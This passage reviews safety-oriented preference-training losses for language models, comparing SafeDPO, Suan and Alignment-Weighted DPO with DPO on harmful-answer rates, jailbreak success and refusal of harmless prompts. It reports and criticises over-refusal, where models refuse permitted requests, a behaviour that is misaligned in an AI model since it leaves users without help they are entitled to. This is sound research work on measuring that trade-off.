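The rules follow from a reward of minus infinity for any unsafe response. Under this reward, a safe response always beats an unsafe one, and the best model never writes anything unsafe. The margin Δ doesn't change this optimum, since the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is already infinite. In a finite run, though, the margin makes training keep widening the gap, because the weight becomes σ(Δ − u). With Δ = 10, a pair at u = 3 still has a weight of 0.999, compared with 0.047 under DPO.

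The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on XSTest. The table includes Safe RLHF, a reinforcement learning method with separate models for reward and harm.

| Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
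| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Kim, Kim and colleagues conclude from the second row that filtering is not enough and that the objective must include safety, but swapping a pair also changes the data. The swapped pairs are the ones in which annotators found the unsafe response more helpful, so they teach a model to refuse when complying would otherwise seem more helpful. On the dataset's test prompts, SafeDPO was already very safe with Δ = 0, where its loss is ordinary DPO. Adding the margin to DPO without the new ordering didn't make it as safe.

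The Balanced DPO experiments support this reading. In their harmful-prompt pairs, the chosen response was already safe and the rejected one unsafe, so SafeDPO had little to reorder. SafeDPO beat DPO by about 2 points on StrongREJECT but did worse than DPO against GCG on all three models, by 19 points on Mistral.

People rated the safety of SafeDPO's answers at 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for the supervised model it started from. But they rated SafeDPO's helpfulness at 0.50, compared with 0.87 for the supervised model. GPT-4 had ranked SafeDPO as the most helpful method, possibly because it counts safety as a form of help, so a developer who relied on GPT-4 would have missed most of the drop in helpfulness.

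### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, designed a loss to prevent both displacement and over-refusal:

−log σ(m + τ) + β[log cosh(a/2) + log cosh(h/2)].

The first part of the loss depends on the policy margin m and uses neither a reference model nor β. Its weight is w = σ(−m − τ). The second part pulls each response's probability back towards its reference value. A training step raises the chosen response's probability with coefficient w − β(σ(a) − ½) and lowers the rejected response's probability with coefficient w + β(σ(h) − ½). The pull towards the reference never exceeds β/2, so it can't outweigh the first part when a pair is badly ranked.

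With the published settings, τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss nearly ignores pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A refusal that starts 10 nats ahead has a weight of 0.00002, against DPO's 0.5. If the compliant answer is 20 nats ahead, the weight is almost 1. Training on that pair balances when w has fallen to 0.05, with the refusal about 2 nats ahead, or seven times as probable. Suan thus corrects wrong rankings, as HyPO does, but aims for a narrow lead. (It also takes no account of length, so a short refusal can look well ranked just because it is short.)

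The researchers taught eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and OR-Bench contains harmless ones that sound harmful. MMLU tests general knowledge. For Arena-Hard, a judge model scored answers to the prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were calculated for this report from each model's results.

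| Training | HarmBench, harmful answers | OR-Bench, harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 59.0% | 3.7 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 54.6% | 3.4 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 58.3% | 3.6 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 49.9% | 2.0 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 57.7% | 3.9 |

Cherednichenko and Klypa describe Suan's results as superior safety alignment. Judged only on refusing harmful requests, DPO did better than Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and harmful-request benchmark. But Suan refuses an eighth as many harmless requests as DPO and keeps more of the model's ability. Suan compares more favourably with IPO, because the two refuse harmless requests equally often and Suan gives fewer than half as many harmful answers.

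During Gemma-2 training, the preferred responses lost a lot of probability under DPO and SafeDPO and much less under Suan. DPO and SafeDPO, the two methods with more displacement, also resisted harmful requests best. Preventing displacement seems to have improved answer quality and reduced over-refusal, but it may have somewhat weakened resistance to harmful requests.

The baselines may be weaker than they could have been. The team tuned Suan on Llama-3.1 using three of the benchmarks reported in the results, but ran the other methods with their published defaults. They also varied β for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama-3.1, and Suan still did better on over-refusal and helpfulness. They don't report a similar search over learning rates. The peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is 40 times the one Razin and colleagues used, although this team trained small adapters, which usually tolerate higher rates.

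### Alignment-Weighted DPO

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, work with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In about 15% of the failures they examined, the reasoning was sound but the answer was unsafe, or the reverse. Their loss applies DPO to the two parts separately:

w_r × (−log σ(u_r)) + w_a × (−log σ(u_a)),

where r stands for the reasoning and a for the answer. A judge model scores the harmfulness of each part, and the weights are proportional to the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If the reasoning differs by 1 point and the answer by 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

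The separate losses also change how the pair weight shrinks. In ordinary DPO, u is the sum over the whole response, so if the reasoning has reached u_r = 3 while the answer is still at 0, both parts get a weight of 0.05. Alignment-Weighted DPO gives the answer a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the model keeps learning from it.

The main experiments use SORRY-Bench with 20 kinds of attack. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. One training route starts with supervised training on ordinary safety data and continues with DPO, while the other starts with safety data that includes reasoning and continues with the new loss.

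| Model | Ordinary safety data | Then DPO | Safety data with reasoning | Then Alignment-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |

On Llama-2, training on the reasoning data alone did better than training on ordinary safety data and then applying DPO. On the two Llama-3 models, the two approaches scored within half a point of each other. Hu and colleagues also compared the two losses on the same data for Llama-3.1-8B. Their loss did better on both safety and MMLU, but there was little room left to improve.

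For Mistral, the published MMLU score is 41.5% with DPO and 54.7% with the new loss. The DPO score and its spread are identical to those for Llama-2, so one of the two rows probably contains a copying error. SORRY-Bench and MMLU don't measure over-refusal.

### Do the losses beat DPO under equal conditions?

Developers usually choose their own method's settings carefully but run competing methods as published. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) instead trained the same model with many losses in one code base. The main comparison covers 20 losses, including DPO, Cal-DPO, DPO-Positive, FocalPO, IPO and the hinge loss, with five runs of each. All the runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, preference pairs made from its own answers to GSM8K problems, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.1.

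With 19 other losses compared to DPO at the usual 5% significance threshold, about one would appear to differ by chance, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.26%. No loss did significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the test problems. SimPO did significantly worse, solving 38.2%.

This doesn't prove that the losses are equivalent. ORPO, which combines supervised training with a preference term, scored 53.9%, and even a 4-point lead was too small to meet the corrected significance threshold. Using the same settings for every loss can also make a comparison unfair, since Tang and colleagues found that different losses need different values of β. The ranking also changed with model size. In a smaller comparison at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9%.

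The training task mattered too. Five methods that differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.6 points of one another on harder mathematics and within 0.5 on general benchmarks. Li didn't test refusals, where the loss might matter more or less than it does in arithmetic. In a smaller comparison on two product-review writing tasks, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found no consistent gain over DPO from IPO, CPO, KTO or ORPO.

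In Yuan's capability study, accuracy on a five-label task fell by 30 points despite a supervised term. The eight runs started at 93.8% and ended between 48.8% and 76.9%. Partway through training, about a fifth of the outputs were labels the model had made up, such as one naming a company's quarterly revenue. Made-up labels later became rarer, but the model chose the wrong valid label more often.

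Most of the preference pairs in that study favoured long analytical answers, but the task on which performance dropped needed a very short one. This mismatch may explain the drop, though the supervised term could also have made the drop smaller or caused part of it.

Two of Yuan's measurement problems also matter for safety tests. Under strict scoring, accuracy on another task appeared to fall to 62% partway through training, but it was 99% once the scorer accepted "1" for "Item 1". The average margin was 7.1 when the model ran with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training, but 3.0 with uncompressed weights. DPO's pair weight is 0.0008 at a margin of 7.1 and 0.05 at 3.0. The Suan experiments also used 4-bit training, so their displacement curves could depend on whether the model ran with compressed weights.

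### How much do tuning, data and benchmarks explain?

Tuning could account for gains as large as most of those reported. When Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama-3.2-3B from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, the attack success rate fell from 6.7% to 0.6%, a larger change than the gap between their method and DPO on any of the four models. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time and MMLU accuracy fell to 26%, about chance level. A new loss that only changes the size of the updates could therefore look much safer or much worse than DPO at a fixed learning rate. A single failed baseline can also distort the comparison, as with the 12-point gain for calibrated DPO in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*.

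Training data accounts for most of SafeDPO's improvement and a large part of Alignment-Weighted DPO's. It accounts for less of the results for Balanced DPO and Suan, because the main competing methods were trained on the same dataset.

Which method appears better depends on the benchmark. DPO scores better than Suan on HarmBench but far worse on OR-Bench. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful-request tests used for Balanced DPO. Scores also don't transfer well between laboratories. SafeDPO responded safely to all of XSTest's harmful prompts in its developers' test, but to 80.5% to 85.5% of them in the Balanced DPO study, which used different models and a different judge.

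On present evidence, protecting the chosen response's probability doesn't reliably make a model refuse more harmful requests. Models trained with Suan, which protects that probability, resist fewer harmful requests than models trained with DPO. Balanced DPO often pushes up the probability of refusals less than DPO does, yet models trained with it resist more harmful requests. The case for protection is stronger where the problem is over-refusal or lost ability. A fairer test would train models with each loss on the same preference pairs, with the same number of tuning runs, and compare how often they give harmful answers at equal rates of over-refusal.

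| Loss | What it changes | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a supervised term | Balance, through a constant push on the chosen response | Prevented the collapse in refusals on SORRY-Bench, but filtering the pairs did better |
| DPO-Positive | Balance, when the chosen response falls below the reference | No refusal test in the original paper; no significant gain in Li's mathematics test |
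| Cal-DPO | Absolute anchor for both responses | Dialogue and summary tests, without refusal rates; no significant gain in Li's mathematics test |
| Bounded DPO | Balance, by limiting the credit for lowering the rejected response | No known refusal test |
| SquaredPO | Weight and balance | Tested on summaries and chat |
| Balanced DPO | Balance | Safer than DPO on three models; over-refusal not measured |
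| SafeDPO | Data, and weight through a margin | Very safe in its developers' tests, with more over-refusal; mostly due to the data |
| Suan | Weight, and an absolute anchor to the reference | Far less over-refusal than DPO, but more harmful answers |
| Alignment-Weighted DPO | Weight for each part of the response, and data with reasoning | Fewer successful attacks than DPO on four models, by less than half a point on two |
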